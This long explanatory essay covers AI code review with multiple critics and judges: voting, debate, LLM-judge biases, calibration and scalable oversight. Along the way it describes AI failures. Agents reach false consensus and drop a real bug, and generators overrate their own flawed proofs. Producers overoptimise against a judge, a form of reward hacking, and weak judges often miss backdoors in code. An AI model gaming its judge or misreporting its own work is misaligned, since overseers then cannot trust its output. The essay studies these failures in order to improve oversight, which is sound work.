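The two-vote rule catches more real faults and raises fewer false alarms than a single critic, even though it only involves counting votes. Requiring a third vote loses more than half of the remaining real faults and removes less than one false alarm.

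Pooling followed by a judge beats the two-vote rule here, but that result depends on the judge's assumed accuracy. To win on both counts, the judge must keep at least 73% of the real findings and at most 15% of the false ones. A single model may not manage that, but several mediocre ones might. If three verifiers are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, a majority vote keeps 90% of real findings and 10% of false ones, the same as the judge in the table.

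Anthropic's review service uses this kind of vote, according to @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」 1日3万の変更をさばくAnthropicが明かす、差し戻し40％減のコードレビュー術*, a Japanese summary of a post that Anthropic published in October 2026. Verification agents vote on each finding, and the service posts it only if enough of them agree. Because the agents vote on a claim they have been given, a critic's silence about a problem it never considered doesn't count as a vote against the finding.

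The table also assumes that the critics' mistakes are unrelated and that every real fault is equally easy to see, and neither is likely. Any critic that reads only the refund function could make C's false finding. If each of the four reports it 60% of the time, it passes the two-vote rule 82% of the time. A subtle real fault that each critic catches only 10% of the time passes 5% of the time, the same rate as a random false alarm. The number of votes depends on how readily models think of a claim, and many of the faults most worth catching are ones that most models miss.

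The judge's mistakes must also be unrelated to the critics'. A judge that runs on the same model as C and sees only the same file would probably accept C's finding. Judges have their own biases too.

### Weighting critics by their record

A vote can give more weight to critics that have been right before. This requires two rates for each critic: *a*, the chance that it flags a real fault, and *b*, the chance that it flags a false one. The odds that a finding is real are then

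odds after the reviews = odds before × (a/b for each critic that flagged it) × ((1 − a)/(1 − b) for each critic that did not)

Say that half of all findings are real, so the odds start at 1, and that the three critics have these records:

| Critic | Flags a real fault | Flags a false one | Factor if it flags | Factor if it is silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 5% | 12 | 0.42 |
| B | 10% | 5% | 2 | 0.95 |
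| C | 50% | 40% | 1.25 | 0.83 |

A's finding about partial refunds has final odds of 12 × 0.95 × 0.83, or about 9.5 to 1, a probability of 90%. C's finding about unknown orders has final odds of 0.42 × 0.95 × 1.25, or 0.5 to 1, a probability of 33%. Each finding had one vote, but the records lead to clearly different probabilities. B's approval hardly affects the result because B approves nearly everything.

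A finding with a probability of 33% can still be worth reporting. Under the formula that OpenAI's researchers proposed for code review, a possible fault that would waste an hour is worth reporting if its probability is above about 21%. For C's finding, opening the other file makes more sense, because that would settle the matter in a minute.

The two rates are easy to calculate if someone has established which past findings were real. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate them when nobody has. They were interested in doctors whose records of the same patient disagreed. Applied to critics, the method works as follows:

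1. Guess how likely each finding is to be real, for example from the share of critics that reported it.
2. Treat those guesses as correct and calculate each critic's two rates.
3. Use the rates to recalculate how likely each finding is to be real.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

A critic that often agrees with the emerging answer gains weight, and one that flags things at random loses it. The method needs many findings reviewed by the same critics, and in its basic form it assumes that their mistakes are unrelated once the truth is known. AI critics can break that assumption. If three critics run on one model and share its mistakes, they will agree with each other and the method will rate them as reliable. It will rate a fourth critic as unreliable for noticing a fault the others all miss. Even a small set of findings checked by people or tests helps guard against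 this.

### GitHub's Lite, Balanced and Max tiers

GitHub uses either voting or a judge in Copilot code review, depending on the tier. Help Net Security reported on the three tiers in December 2026. The Lite tier merges duplicate findings with single LLM calls, counts how many reviewers reported each one, and suppresses those below a threshold. The Balanced and Max tiers give all the findings to another agent, which can open files outside the change, check each claim and drop minor remarks. GitHub calls this *agentic aggregation*.

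| | Lite | Balanced | Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 4 GPT-5.6 Luna | 3 GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 GPT-6.1 Sol, 2 Claude Opus 5.5, 2 GPT-6 Astra |
| Filter | Vote | GPT-6 Astra as judge | GPT-6.1 Sol as judge |
| Estimated share of issues caught | 57% | 61% | 67% |
| Precision | 69% | 75% | 73% |
| Findings per review | 1.24 | 1.14 | 2.01 |
| Median time | 3.8 minutes | 3.9 minutes | 12.4 minutes |
| Median cost | $0.19 | $1.18 | $7.90 |

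Balanced costs about six times as much as Lite, catches four percentage points more of the issues, and has higher precision. Max costs nearly seven times as much as Balanced, catches another six percentage points, and has slightly lower precision. Max can still be good value for a change to a payment system, where one missed bug may cost thousands of dollars.

The table doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the filter, because the tiers also use different numbers of reviewers and different models. In the post on Releasebot, GitHub writes that agentic aggregation gave higher-quality findings than voting in its experiments, but it gives no figures comparing the two methods with the same reviewers.

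The recall figures are probably too high. GitHub estimates recall by comparing Copilot's findings with issues that other agents or people raised on the same change, so a bug everyone missed doesn't count against any tier. GitHub also used different samples for different tiers. It tested Lite and Balanced in experiments covering 1.4 million proposed changes, including customers' work, but tested Max on 30,000 reviews inside GitHub and Microsoft.

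Help Net Security's *GitHub’s ReviewBench puts AI code reviewers to the test* (2026) reports a cleaner comparison, on Lite alone, in which GitHub replaced a single reviewer with several independent runs combined into one review. Recall rose by 13.6%, and the share of comments that seemed to prompt a code change rose by 8%. Cost per review fell by 8%, presumably because the new reviewers run on a smaller model. The rise in comments that prompted changes is less certain than the drop in cost, because an AI model decided which comments to count.

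### Letting the critics discuss it

Critics can also argue with each other until they agree, whereas votes and judges both keep them apart. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) tested multi-agent debate, in which models revise their answers after reading each other's. Debate gave better results than a single model on tasks including arithmetic and school maths.

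A debate also collects several answers, though, and that helps even when nobody discusses them. *Should we be going MAD?* (Smit, Duckworth and colleagues, 2023) compared debate with cheaper methods. Qiu and Gill summarise it as finding that debate is sensitive to the choice of prompts and rules, and may do no better than methods without discussion.

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, separated the effect of having several answers from the effect of discussing them, and found that a simple majority vote accounted for most of the gain. To explain this, they used a mathematical model in which each agent treats the others' answers as evidence and shifts its own belief accordingly. They proved that belief in the correct answer is then a *martingale*, meaning that its expected value after the next step equals its current value, like a gambler's money in a fair game.

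For example, three critics might put the chance that a finding is real at 90%, 30% and 30%, which averages 50%. Under the model, the expected average stays at 50% however long they discuss it. About half of these discussions could end with all three critics sure that the finding is real, and the other half with all three sure that it is false. The disagreement would look settled either way, but the critics would be right no more often than before.

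The proof applies only when critics learn nothing from each other except what the others believe. If critic A runs two $60 refunds and shows the others that the shop paid $120, they have a reason to change their minds regardless of how many critics agree. Discussion can therefore help if it brings out new evidence. Otherwise, the critics may as well vote, which takes less computation.

### False consensus

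Adversarial Review, which had the best results on LiveCodeBench, also shows how a discussion can go wrong. Qiu and Gill ran only the discussion between reviewer and challenger, without any editing, on SWE-PRBench, a set of 100 real proposed code changes. GPT-5.2 compared each method's comments with those human reviewers made on the same changes.

This time, discussion made the reviews slightly worse. Adversarial Review had the lowest F1, at 0.457, compared with 0.495 for a single reviewer, 0.503 for two reviewers' pooled results, and 0.501 for MARS, whose reviewers don't communicate with each other.

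In one case, the reviewer approved a change that contained a bug. The challenger raised a concern about it that Qiu and Gill later confirmed by hand. The reviewer replied with a general argument about the file and quoted no code. The challenger then changed its verdict to agreement, so the final review left out the bug. F1 on this change was 0.286, compared with 0.667 for MARS, which caught the bug.

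Another review failed in the opposite direction. The reviewer reported one real bug and two or three tentative concerns. The challenger agreed with all of them and added a speculative bug of its own. GPT-5.2 classified three of the five resulting comments as fabricated, and the review's F1 score was 0.250.

Qiu and Gill call both failures *false consensus*. The agents were supposed to agree, and agreeing was easier than finding out who was right. This is particularly misleading because it looks like confirmation by a second reviewer. Someone who reads only the final review cannot tell that the challenger noticed the bug and then dropped it.

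Their remedy was to change the prompts. At first, the challenger could only agree or disagree. In the revised version, it has three options, and the reviewer must respond to each in a set way:

- **Agree.** The reviewer keeps all its findings.
- **Disagree, with evidence.** The challenger cites code that contradicts a finding, and the reviewer revises the finding accordingly.
- **Disagree, with a concern.** The challenger has an objection but no code that proves it. The reviewer must then cite code that confirms the bug and keep the finding, or cite code that refutes it and drop the finding.

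In the refund example, the challenger might ask what happens when a customer requests a second partial refund. Under the old rules, the reviewer could reply that the function checks the amount, and the challenger might accept this. Under the new rules, the reviewer has to cite the comparison itself, which doesn't account for earlier refunds.

With the new prompts, F1 rose from 0.457 to 0.533, the highest of the methods tested. The number of agents and the way they communicated stayed the same, so the improvement came from the wording or from chance. But Qiu and Gill wrote the new rules after studying failures on these 100 changes, then tested them on the same 100, which tends to exaggerate a gain. A lead of 0.03 over independent reviewers could easily vanish on new code. The score is also based on matching human comments, so a method loses points for reporting a real bug that the human reviewers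 missed. The experiment is good evidence that false consensus happens, but weaker evidence that evidence-tagged discussion works better than keeping the reviewers apart.

The requirement to cite code might not have prevented C's mistake either. C can cite the refund function accurately and still be wrong, because the code that refutes its finding is in another file. The critics or a judge still have to check that file.

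A workflow that uses discussion can guard against false consensus by saving each critic's verdict before the discussion begins. If a critic later drops a finding even though no one has cited new code or run a test, a program can detect that and send the finding to a judge. In the first failure that Qiu and Gill describe, this rule would have kept the bug under review.

### Ranking the findings and returning them

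Once the system decides which findings stand, it must tell the producer which to handle first. GitHub gives this job to a separate agent with written criteria. A *critical* finding is a concrete problem that the developer should fix before merging the change. A *moderate* one affects behavior but is unlikely to do serious harm, and a *low* one is a small improvement that can wait. The ignored partial refunds are a critical finding because the shop loses money each time.

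A system should record the severity of a finding separately from confidence in it. A single voting threshold for all findings ignores severity. Requiring one vote for a critical finding and three for a low-severity one would better reflect the harm that mistakes cause, provided that critics cannot get a weak finding published by calling it critical. That is a reason to have someone other than the critic assign the severity label.

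Severity labels seem less reliable in Lite, GitHub's cheapest tier. According to the post on Releasebot, developers fixed a slightly larger share of critical findings than of moderate ones in Balanced (70.0% against 67.7%) and Max (76.3% against 74.4%). In Lite, they fixed a smaller share of the critical ones (59.9% against 63.3%). Some of Lite's critical findings probably deserved a lower label or were wrong.

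Anthropic's service tags its comments as important, a nitpick or pre-existing, @IT reports. The pre-existing tag marks a bug that was in the code before the current change. This is useful to a producer because a finding can be real even if the change didn't cause it. The service leaves out comments only about style or tidying.

The producer should then receive one list of findings, each with the requirement the work breaks and a test that will show when the fault is gone. In the refund example, the list contains only A's finding. The ruling on C's finding belongs in the record, with the name of the file that performs the check. Otherwise the next critic may report the check as missing, and the judge will have to look for that file again.

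### Recording how the producer answered

A producer can ignore a finding without saying so, especially in a long list. To prevent this, the system can compare the list with the producer's response and give each finding one of four outcomes:

- *Conceded*: the producer accepts the finding and changes the work.
- *Answered*: the producer keeps the work as it is and gives a reason.
- *Partial*: the producer deals with some of the finding.
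- *Dropped*: the producer does not respond to it.

Byun and colleagues counted these outcomes in their study of scientific hypotheses, in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted as both producer and critic. A second model split the critiques into 332 separate demands. The producer conceded 61% of them, answered 27%, partly addressed 9% and did not respond to 3%.

The high rate of concession is harder to interpret because no experiment had yet shown which hypotheses were correct, so nobody knows how many of the demands deserved a concession. Byun and colleagues also ran the process several times from the same starting hypotheses. Without critique, repeated runs ended with the same explanations. With one round of critique, 58% to 76% of the matched explanations differed between runs. More runs would probably have agreed if the critique had been steering the producer towards the best available explanation.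 The producer may have accepted whatever objections the critic happened to raise, although several different explanations could also have been equally good. The study covered only four experimental findings.

A producer's concession doesn't prove that the critic's finding was right. A conceded finding should also stay open until its test passes, as the notes in Opera do. A producer who disputes a finding needs evidence too. The answer "Another file handles this" closes a finding only if the producer names the file and the judge confirms that the check is there.

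In Anthropic's service, every finding blocks the change until someone fixes it or closes it with a reason. GitHub (2026) lets developers choose a reason when they close one of Copilot's comments: "Addressed", "Won't fix" or "Incorrect". "Won't fix" can mean that the fault is real but not worth the effort, while "Incorrect" means that the critic raised a false alarm. A system that records both as rejected will underrate a critic that reports real but minor faults. If recorded separately, these reasons could supply the checked findings that a weighted vote needs, though developers' judgments can also be wrong.

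### When the request itself is unclear

Some conflicts remain after everyone has read the same files and run the same tests. For example, R1 allows refunds only within 30 days of payment. A customer asks for a refund on day 29, but the shop's staff don't process the request until day 32, and the function does not issue the refund. One critic reports this as a fault because the customer asked in time, while another approves because the refund would have gone out after the limit.

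Both critics can cite R1, and both describe the code correctly. A three-to-one vote would show which reading the models tend to choose, not what the shop intended. A longer discussion might even do harm, because the critics could agree on one reading and nobody would learn that another was possible. The failed Astropy patch began similarly, when the agents settled a question about the request on their own.

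A system can detect many of these conflicts by asking each critic for an input, the result the code gives for it, and the result it should give. If the critics disagree about what the code does, a test will settle it. If they disagree only about what it should do, they need an answer from whoever wrote the requirement. The judge should then stop and ask the approver a concrete question: if a customer asks on day 29 and staff handle the request on day 32, does the shop pay? The approver's answer then goes into R1.

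## How far an AI judge can be trusted

A judge can settle a dispute about code by opening the right file, but the judge is usually an LLM too, so its rulings can be wrong for the same reasons as the critics' findings.

### What independence requires

An independent judge made neither the work nor the findings, cannot tell who did, and is not rewarded for a particular verdict. A judge that drafted the refund function would probably be lenient about it. One that wrote critic C's finding has already concluded that the order check is missing, and one that can tell critic A runs on a stronger model may accept A's claim without trying two $60 refunds. Rewards are easier to overlook, but a judge trained on developers' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings learns to drop findings that developers dislike, including some correct ones.

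A fresh session meets the first two conditions only in a narrow sense, because another session of the same model may have written the findings. In GitHub's Max tier, GPT-6.1 Sol rules on findings from eight reviewers, four of which are also GPT-6.1 Sol. GitHub could check for favouritism by comparing how often the judge is wrong about Sol's findings and about the other four reviewers' findings, using findings that people have already confirmed or refuted.

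### Order and length

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) popularised AI judges with *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, in which a model compared pairs of chatbot answers. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with human preferences 85% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81% of the time. The paper also found several biases in the AI judges.

*Order bias* is a preference for an answer because of where it appears. To measure it, researchers show the judge the same pair of answers in both orders and count how often the verdict changes. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in only 65% of cases. The usual remedy is to run both orders and accept a verdict only if it is the same in both, which doubles the computation. When a judge reads a long list of findings, shuffling the list takes less computation and stops the same critic from always benefiting, though it doesn't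 remove the bias.

*Length bias* is a preference for longer answers. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained lists and padded each one with a reworded copy of its own list. GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model preferred the padded version 91% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-4. Newer judges can still make this mistake. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2026 experiment by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues in which long medical answers kept their high scores even when paired with unrelated questions. It helps to limit each finding to one claim, one location and one piece of evidence, so that critic C can't win by writing three confident paragraphs where critic A wrote one line.

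### Self-preference

*Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to rate its own model's output too highly. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) linked it to a model's ability to recognise its own writing. They asked models to pick out their own summaries of news articles from those by other models or people, and then to rate the summaries. When they trained models to recognise their own writing better, self-preference rose too.

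It is hard to measure because a model that ranks its own answer first may simply have written the best answer. Ansari and colleagues avoid this by comparing how different judges rank the *same* answer:

self-preference = (average rank from the other models) − (rank from the answer's own model)

Rank 1 is best. If seven other judges rank an answer 4.5 on average and the model that wrote it ranks it third, the difference is +1.5 positions.

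In one study, eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answered 620 questions that doctors had asked in practice. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, with the names removed and the order shuffled. All eight favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 positions, including those whose answers ranked among the weakest. The judges included GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, so the bias persists in newer models. In simulated consultations with patients, the bias was smaller, at 0.53 to 0.62 positions.

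Hiding which model wrote each answer isn't enough to remove the bias. When Ansari and colleagues revealed the models' names, the bias fell slightly, by 0.094 positions. It also persisted with and without a scoring rubric.

An LLM judge may favour its own output because of its style, since LLMs tend to favour text that is predictable to them. The model may also apply the same standard when judging an answer as when writing one. This could bias it towards its own answers even if it doesn't recognise them as its own, and the bias would be just as harmful in a review.

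The measure compares judges with each other, not with doctors, so the model that wrote an answer may sometimes be right about it and the other seven wrong. Ranking medical answers is also a different task from ruling on a bug. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that judges make more mistakes on hard questions, and that a mistake in favour of a judge's own answer can look like bias. It proposes counting only how much more often a judge prefers its own wrong answer than a similarly wrong answer from another model of about the same ability. If a judge picks its own wrong answer over a correct one 40% of the time, and the other model's wrong answer 35% of the time, only five of those 40 percentage points are evidence of self-preference.

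Choosing a different model from the same company may not help much. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites work by Pombal and colleagues that found judges favoured their own model family even when scoring answers against a rubric. It is better to use a judge from a different family than the producer and, where possible, than most of the critics.

### One judge or a panel

Ansari and colleagues found that no judge in their experiment was neutral about its own answers, and they recommend panels that mix model families. If one judge on a panel of three ranks an answer 1.22 positions too high and the other two are unbiased, the panel's average is off by only 0.41 positions.

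*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) compared a panel of three small models from different companies with GPT-4 as the only judge. The panel's scores matched human judgments better, showed less favouritism, and cost less than a seventh as much. Those models are long out of date, and the result may not hold today, because a strong current judge can open files and run tests that a small one might handle badly.

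A panel only dilutes biases that its members don't share. If all three judges prefer long findings, so does the panel. The same is true of ordinary errors. When the judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, averaging n scores reduces random error only as much as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

unrelated judges would. With ρ = 0.5, three judges are worth 1.5 and nine are worth 1.8, and no number of them is worth more than two. Nobody should read 0.5 as a measured value for code review, but LLMs share enough wrong answers that a nine-model panel is probably poor value. Two or three judges from different families, plus a test wherever one is possible, seems more sensible.

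### Calibrating a judge on human-labelled cases

A judge with known error rates can be useful even if those rates are fairly high. To measure them, a team draws a random sample of the work the judge will see, has people label each piece as good or bad without seeing the judge's verdict, and calculates what share of the good work and what share of the bad work the judge passes.

Suppose the judge passes 95% of good work and 30% of bad work, and in daily use it passes 80% of everything. The share of work that is actually good is

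(observed pass rate − pass rate for bad work) / (pass rate for good work − pass rate for bad work)

which is (0.80 − 0.30) / (0.95 − 0.30), or about 77%. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how many people have a disease from an imperfect test. For 1,000 pieces of work, the numbers are as follows.

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good work | 731 | 38 | 769 |
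| Bad work | 69 | 162 | 231 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

Of the 800 pieces the judge passes, 731 (about 91%) are good. Someone who uses all of them will get a bad piece about once in every 12.

That 91% depends on the producer as well as the judge. If only half of the work were good, the same judge would pass 62.5% of it, and only 76% of what it passed would be good. The judge's two rates can also change, because a better producer's mistakes may be mostly subtle ones. A team should recalibrate whenever it replaces the producer, the judge or the judge's prompt.

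Small samples are another weakness. A random sample of 100 pieces contains only about 23 bad ones, so if the judge passes 30% of them, that rate has a 95% margin of error of about 19 points. With the other figures unchanged, the share of good work could be anywhere from 67% to 82%. Labelling more bad pieces narrows the range. Planting faults is an easy way to get more bad pieces, but a judge may catch planted faults more easily than natural ones.

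Calibration also depends on the people who supply the labels. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers of open-source projects review 296 AI-written code changes. The changes were written for SWE-bench Verified, the set of software issues on which Qiu and Gill tested their scheme, and the judge was a set of automated tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore reports every score as a share of this 68%, so an AI system would have an adjusted score of 50% if maintainers approved 34% of its changes.

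According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests, and the adjusted approval rate was on average 24 percentage points below the test score. Some rejections were about style or project standards, but a fair number were for code that didn't fix the problem. The maintainers didn't know which changes came from an AI, which makes the comparison fairer. The models tested, up to GPT-5, are now old, so the gap may have changed. A judge that relied on those tests would have had the same gap, and checking its verdicts against the tests would have shown no errors.

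### Why high agreement can hide serious misses

Teams often summarise calibration as the share of cases in which the judge and a person agree. This is misleading when one verdict is much more common than the other. If 980 of 1,000 changes are sound, a judge that passes everything agrees with a perfect human reviewer 98% of the time.

*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. It is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), the same form as the κ that Goel and colleagues used for pairs of models, but it defines chance agreement differently. Here, it is how often the two would agree if each gave out its usual share of passes and fails at random. The judge that passes everything has a kappa of 0.

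Now suppose the judge catches 10 of the 20 faulty changes and raises no false alarms. Observed agreement is 99%. Chance agreement is 0.98 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.01, or 97.04%, so kappa is 0.0196/0.0296, or 0.66. Researchers commonly describe a value above 0.6 as "substantial" agreement, yet this judge misses half the faults.

Kappa can be even higher when serious faults are a small part of a larger group of faults, because the formula gives every missed fault the same weight. Suppose 300 of 1,000 changes are faulty, 290 in minor ways such as spelling mistakes and 10 because they pay customers twice. A judge that catches every minor fault but misses all 10 double payments has 99% agreement and a kappa of 0.98.

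The fix is to report the miss rate for serious faults separately, but that takes more cases than most teams have. If a judge catches all 10 serious faults in a sample, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% would require a sample of about 300 serious faults, with the judge catching every one.

### Can a weaker judge reach the truth by hearing both sides?

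So far, people who could recognise good work supplied the labels. That becomes harder when the producer and critics know more than the judge or the people checking the judge. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed having two equally capable AI systems argue opposite sides before a weaker judge, in the hope that a lie is harder to defend than to expose.

In the refund example, one side claims the draft meets R2. The other replies that a second $60 refund on a $100 order would go through. The first side must then name the line of code that blocks it, and no such line exists. The judge doesn't have to understand the whole program, because the argument narrows to one point it can check.

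Irving and colleagues supported the idea with a result from complexity theory. A judge that can do only a modest amount of checking can settle problems whose answers come with a short proof, a class called NP. If two debaters play perfectly, the same judge can in principle settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that most theorists believe is much larger. In a small experiment, a judge had to identify handwritten digits from six pixels of each image. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random, and 88.9% of the time when two debaters took turns choosing them.

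Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tried this with language in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Two models that had read a long story argued for different answers to a question about it, and the judge saw only their arguments and quotations. A program marked which quotations came from the story. Accuracy rose from 48% to 76% for weaker AI judges and from 60% to 88% for people. Making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate, which suggests persuasion helped the honest side more.

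Those judges gained partly because the debaters showed them passages they could not otherwise read. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested a wider range of tasks in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. They compared debate with *consultancy*, in which one model argues for an answer that may be right or wrong, and with a judge answering alone. Debate beat consultancy on every type of task. It also beat the lone judge when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't, but results were mixed on tasks such as maths and coding, where the judge had the same information as the debaters.

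Code review is usually closer to the second case, because the judge can open the same files. A debate may still help if the judge would otherwise look in the wrong place, but running the code would often settle the point faster. A judge that reads only a critic's case against the work, with no reply, is in much the same position as a judge in consultancy, which had poor results.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimates how often a weaker system can successfully oversee a stronger one. At a gap of 400 Elo points, where the stronger player in chess would score about 91%, oversight succeeded about 52% of the time in a debate game and about 10% when the task was to detect a backdoor in code. The games were artificial, but a judge much weaker than the producer seems unreliable for catching deliberate sabotage.

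The original argument also has a theoretical gap. A dishonest debater can split a false claim into so many hard steps that the honest debater knows something is wrong but can't find the faulty step. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) describes a form of debate that avoids this problem, but it works only if small errors in estimating the individual steps don't change the conclusion. A judge may not be able to tell whether an argument meets this condition.

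### Checking the judge itself

A judge can also give the right verdict for the wrong reason. If it fails the refund function because of C's claim about unknown orders, the verdict is right, since the draft breaks R2. But the producer will add an unnecessary check, and the shop will still pay $120.

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, ran into this problem while training a model to judge mathematical proofs. Their *verifier* reads a proof, lists its faults and scores it: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or omitted details, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. Mathematicians had scored a set of proofs in the same way. At first, the verifier's reward for each proof was

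1 − |its score − the expert's score|

A verifier that gave a flawed proof the correct score of 0 earned the full reward even if it had invented the flaw.

The researchers therefore also had mathematicians score the verifier's written analyses, and used these scores to train a *meta-verifier*, which checks whether the faults named in an analysis exist and whether they justify the verifier's score. The new reward multiplies the old one by the meta-verifier's score, so a correct verdict based on an invented fault can now receive a reward of zero.

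The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores. But the meta-verifier measured that quality, and the verifier had just been trained to earn high ratings from it, so part of the rise could come from learning what the meta-verifier rates highly. The final proofs provide better evidence because human experts graded them. With a large amount of computation, the system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates. These results are evidence that the whole system works, but they don't isolate the meta-verifier's contribution.

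Shao and colleagues also saw the familiar leniency in self-review. When they asked the proof generator to write and assess a proof in the same reply, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws. They then based 76% of its reward on the proof and 24% on the accuracy of its self-assessment. A generator that writes a worthless proof now receives 0.24 if it admits this and describes the flaws accurately, and nothing if it calls the proof perfect.

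A meta-verifier checks only the faults the verifier named, so it does not affect recall. To improve recall, the researchers ran the verifier many times. In their hardest searches, the process stopped early only if a proof passed all 64 checks. If each check independently has a 10% chance of catching a flaw, the chance that all 64 miss it is about 0.1%. If each check has only a 1% chance, that figure rises to 53%.

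### When the producer learns to please the judge

Calibration describes how a judge performs on work that nobody has adapted to it. In a review loop, producers adapt their work to the judge by revising it until the judge accepts it.

The judge from the calibration example passes 30% of bad work. Suppose the producer may submit each piece up to five times, changes nothing important between attempts, and the judge's mistakes are unrelated from one attempt to the next. A bad piece then has an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of passing at some point, and nearly all good work passes. Only 80% of the work that passes is good, compared with 91% after a single attempt and 77% before any judging. Most of the judge's benefit is lost, even though its accuracy on each attempt is unchanged. A workflow can limit this loss by capping the number of attempts and by requiring each new attempt to pass the test from the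 finding that led to the previous rejection.

Training a producer against a judge is a more powerful version of the same process. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large "gold" model in place of human judgment and trained smaller judges to imitate it. They then optimised a producer against a small judge. The small judge's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. When the producer wrote n answers and kept the one that the small judge liked best, the gold score roughly followed

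gold score = d × (α − βd)

where d measures how far the selection has moved the output from the producer's normal answers, and α and β are constants for a given judge. The score peaks at d = α/2β, and beyond that point more optimisation makes the work worse. Larger judges and more training data moved the peak further out but didn't remove it.

The small judge's scores alone don't show where the peak is. A team needs a measurement that the producer never optimises against, such as a human-labelled sample, a second judge that gives no feedback, or tests that the producer doesn't see. If the regular judge's scores keep rising while this measurement stays flat or falls, the producer is learning the judge's weaknesses.

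Shao and colleagues tried to keep their judge, a proof verifier, ahead of the proof generator by retraining it. As the generator improves, it writes proofs whose flaws the verifier may miss in a single attempt, and these proofs are good training examples for the verifier. To label them without people, the researchers ran several verifier analyses on each proof and had several meta-verifier checks vote on whether each reported fault was valid. A proof received the lowest score that any analysis gave it if the votes upheld enough of the analyses giving that score. If no analysis found a valid fault, the proof counted as correct. The researchers sent unclear cases to experts or discarded them. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labelling entirely, and the researchers report that its labels agreed well with expert judgments.

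Retraining of this kind helps with flaws that the verifier catches some of the time. If the verifier never catches a flaw, the process labels the proof correct, and the next verifier is trained on that label. Finding such cases would take occasional expert labels on proofs that passed every check.

### Benchmarks have judges too

A team choosing a critic or a judge will probably look at a benchmark, but many benchmarks use AI judges themselves. GitHub's ReviewBench, released in October 2026, is one of them. Its 219 proposed changes come from 187 public projects in 19 programming languages, according to Help Net Security. GitHub gave more weight to medium and large changes because tiny ones are common but leave little to review.

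GitHub's reference set, the "golden set", combined findings from human reviewers, later code fixes, analysis tools and AI models. GitHub merged duplicates and assessed each finding against a shared rubric. Using several sources is sensible, because human reviewers alone miss a lot of real bugs. But including AI models as a source means the set contains more of the faults that AI models are good at finding.

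This can distort a ranking. Suppose a set of changes has 100 real faults, and critics X and Y each find half of them, independently of each other. The reference set consists of X's 50 faults plus 20 others that people found. Y finds about 25 of X's faults and 10 of the other 20. Measured recall is then 71% for X (50 of 70) and 50% for Y (35 of 70), although the two are equally good. A rubric that removes false findings doesn't correct this, because all 70 faults are real. How much this affects ReviewBench depends on how much of the reference set each model supplied and how closely the tested critics resemble those models.

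ReviewBench reports precision, recall and F1 in two versions. The *grounded* version counts a finding as correct only if it matches the reference set. The *augmented* version also counts any other finding that an AI judge rules valid. Suppose a critic returns 10 findings, of which 5 are in the reference set, 3 are real but missing from it, and 2 are false. The critic's true precision is 80%, but its grounded precision is only 50%. Its augmented precision is 80% if the judge rules correctly, but 100% if the judge also accepts the two false findings. Any self-preference or bias toward long explanations in the judge can therefore distort the augmented score. GitHub mainly compares systems by grounded recall, which limits the judge's influence but leaves the bias from the reference set.

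Developers can also tune their agents to the benchmark. ReviewBench scores every agent with the same AI judge, anyone can inspect the test data, and after an agent's first entry GitHub publishes a new score only if it beats the old one. Each entry runs the full set three times, which averages out some luck, but a developer who submits many slightly different versions will eventually get a higher score by chance or by tuning the agent to the 219 changes and the judge. The leaderboard will show only that score. A new set of changes hidden from developers would better test whether a critic had improved.

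Zhou and Carderera de Diego, who introduced the benchmark, work at Microsoft and GitHub, and GitHub treats tests with real users as the final measure of its own product. Those tests don't use a fixed set of changes, but they still need a judge, since the trial of the Lite tier also relied on an AI model's verdicts.

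## How work is checked against the original specification

A judge can rule correctly on every finding and still pass work that doesn't meet the original request, because the findings cover only what the critics examined. Revision can move the work further from the request, since the producer often works from the latest findings and stops looking at the request.

Suppose the producer of the refund function fixes critic A's finding by looking up earlier refunds in the payment history. In the next round, another critic warns that the function crashes when the history is unavailable, so the producer makes it continue without the history. The crash is gone, the test with two $60 refunds still passes, and the critics have nothing left to report. But when the history is unavailable, a customer can again collect $120 on a $100 order. A reviewer who rereads R2 and sees the word "never" has a reason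 to ask when the limit might fail.

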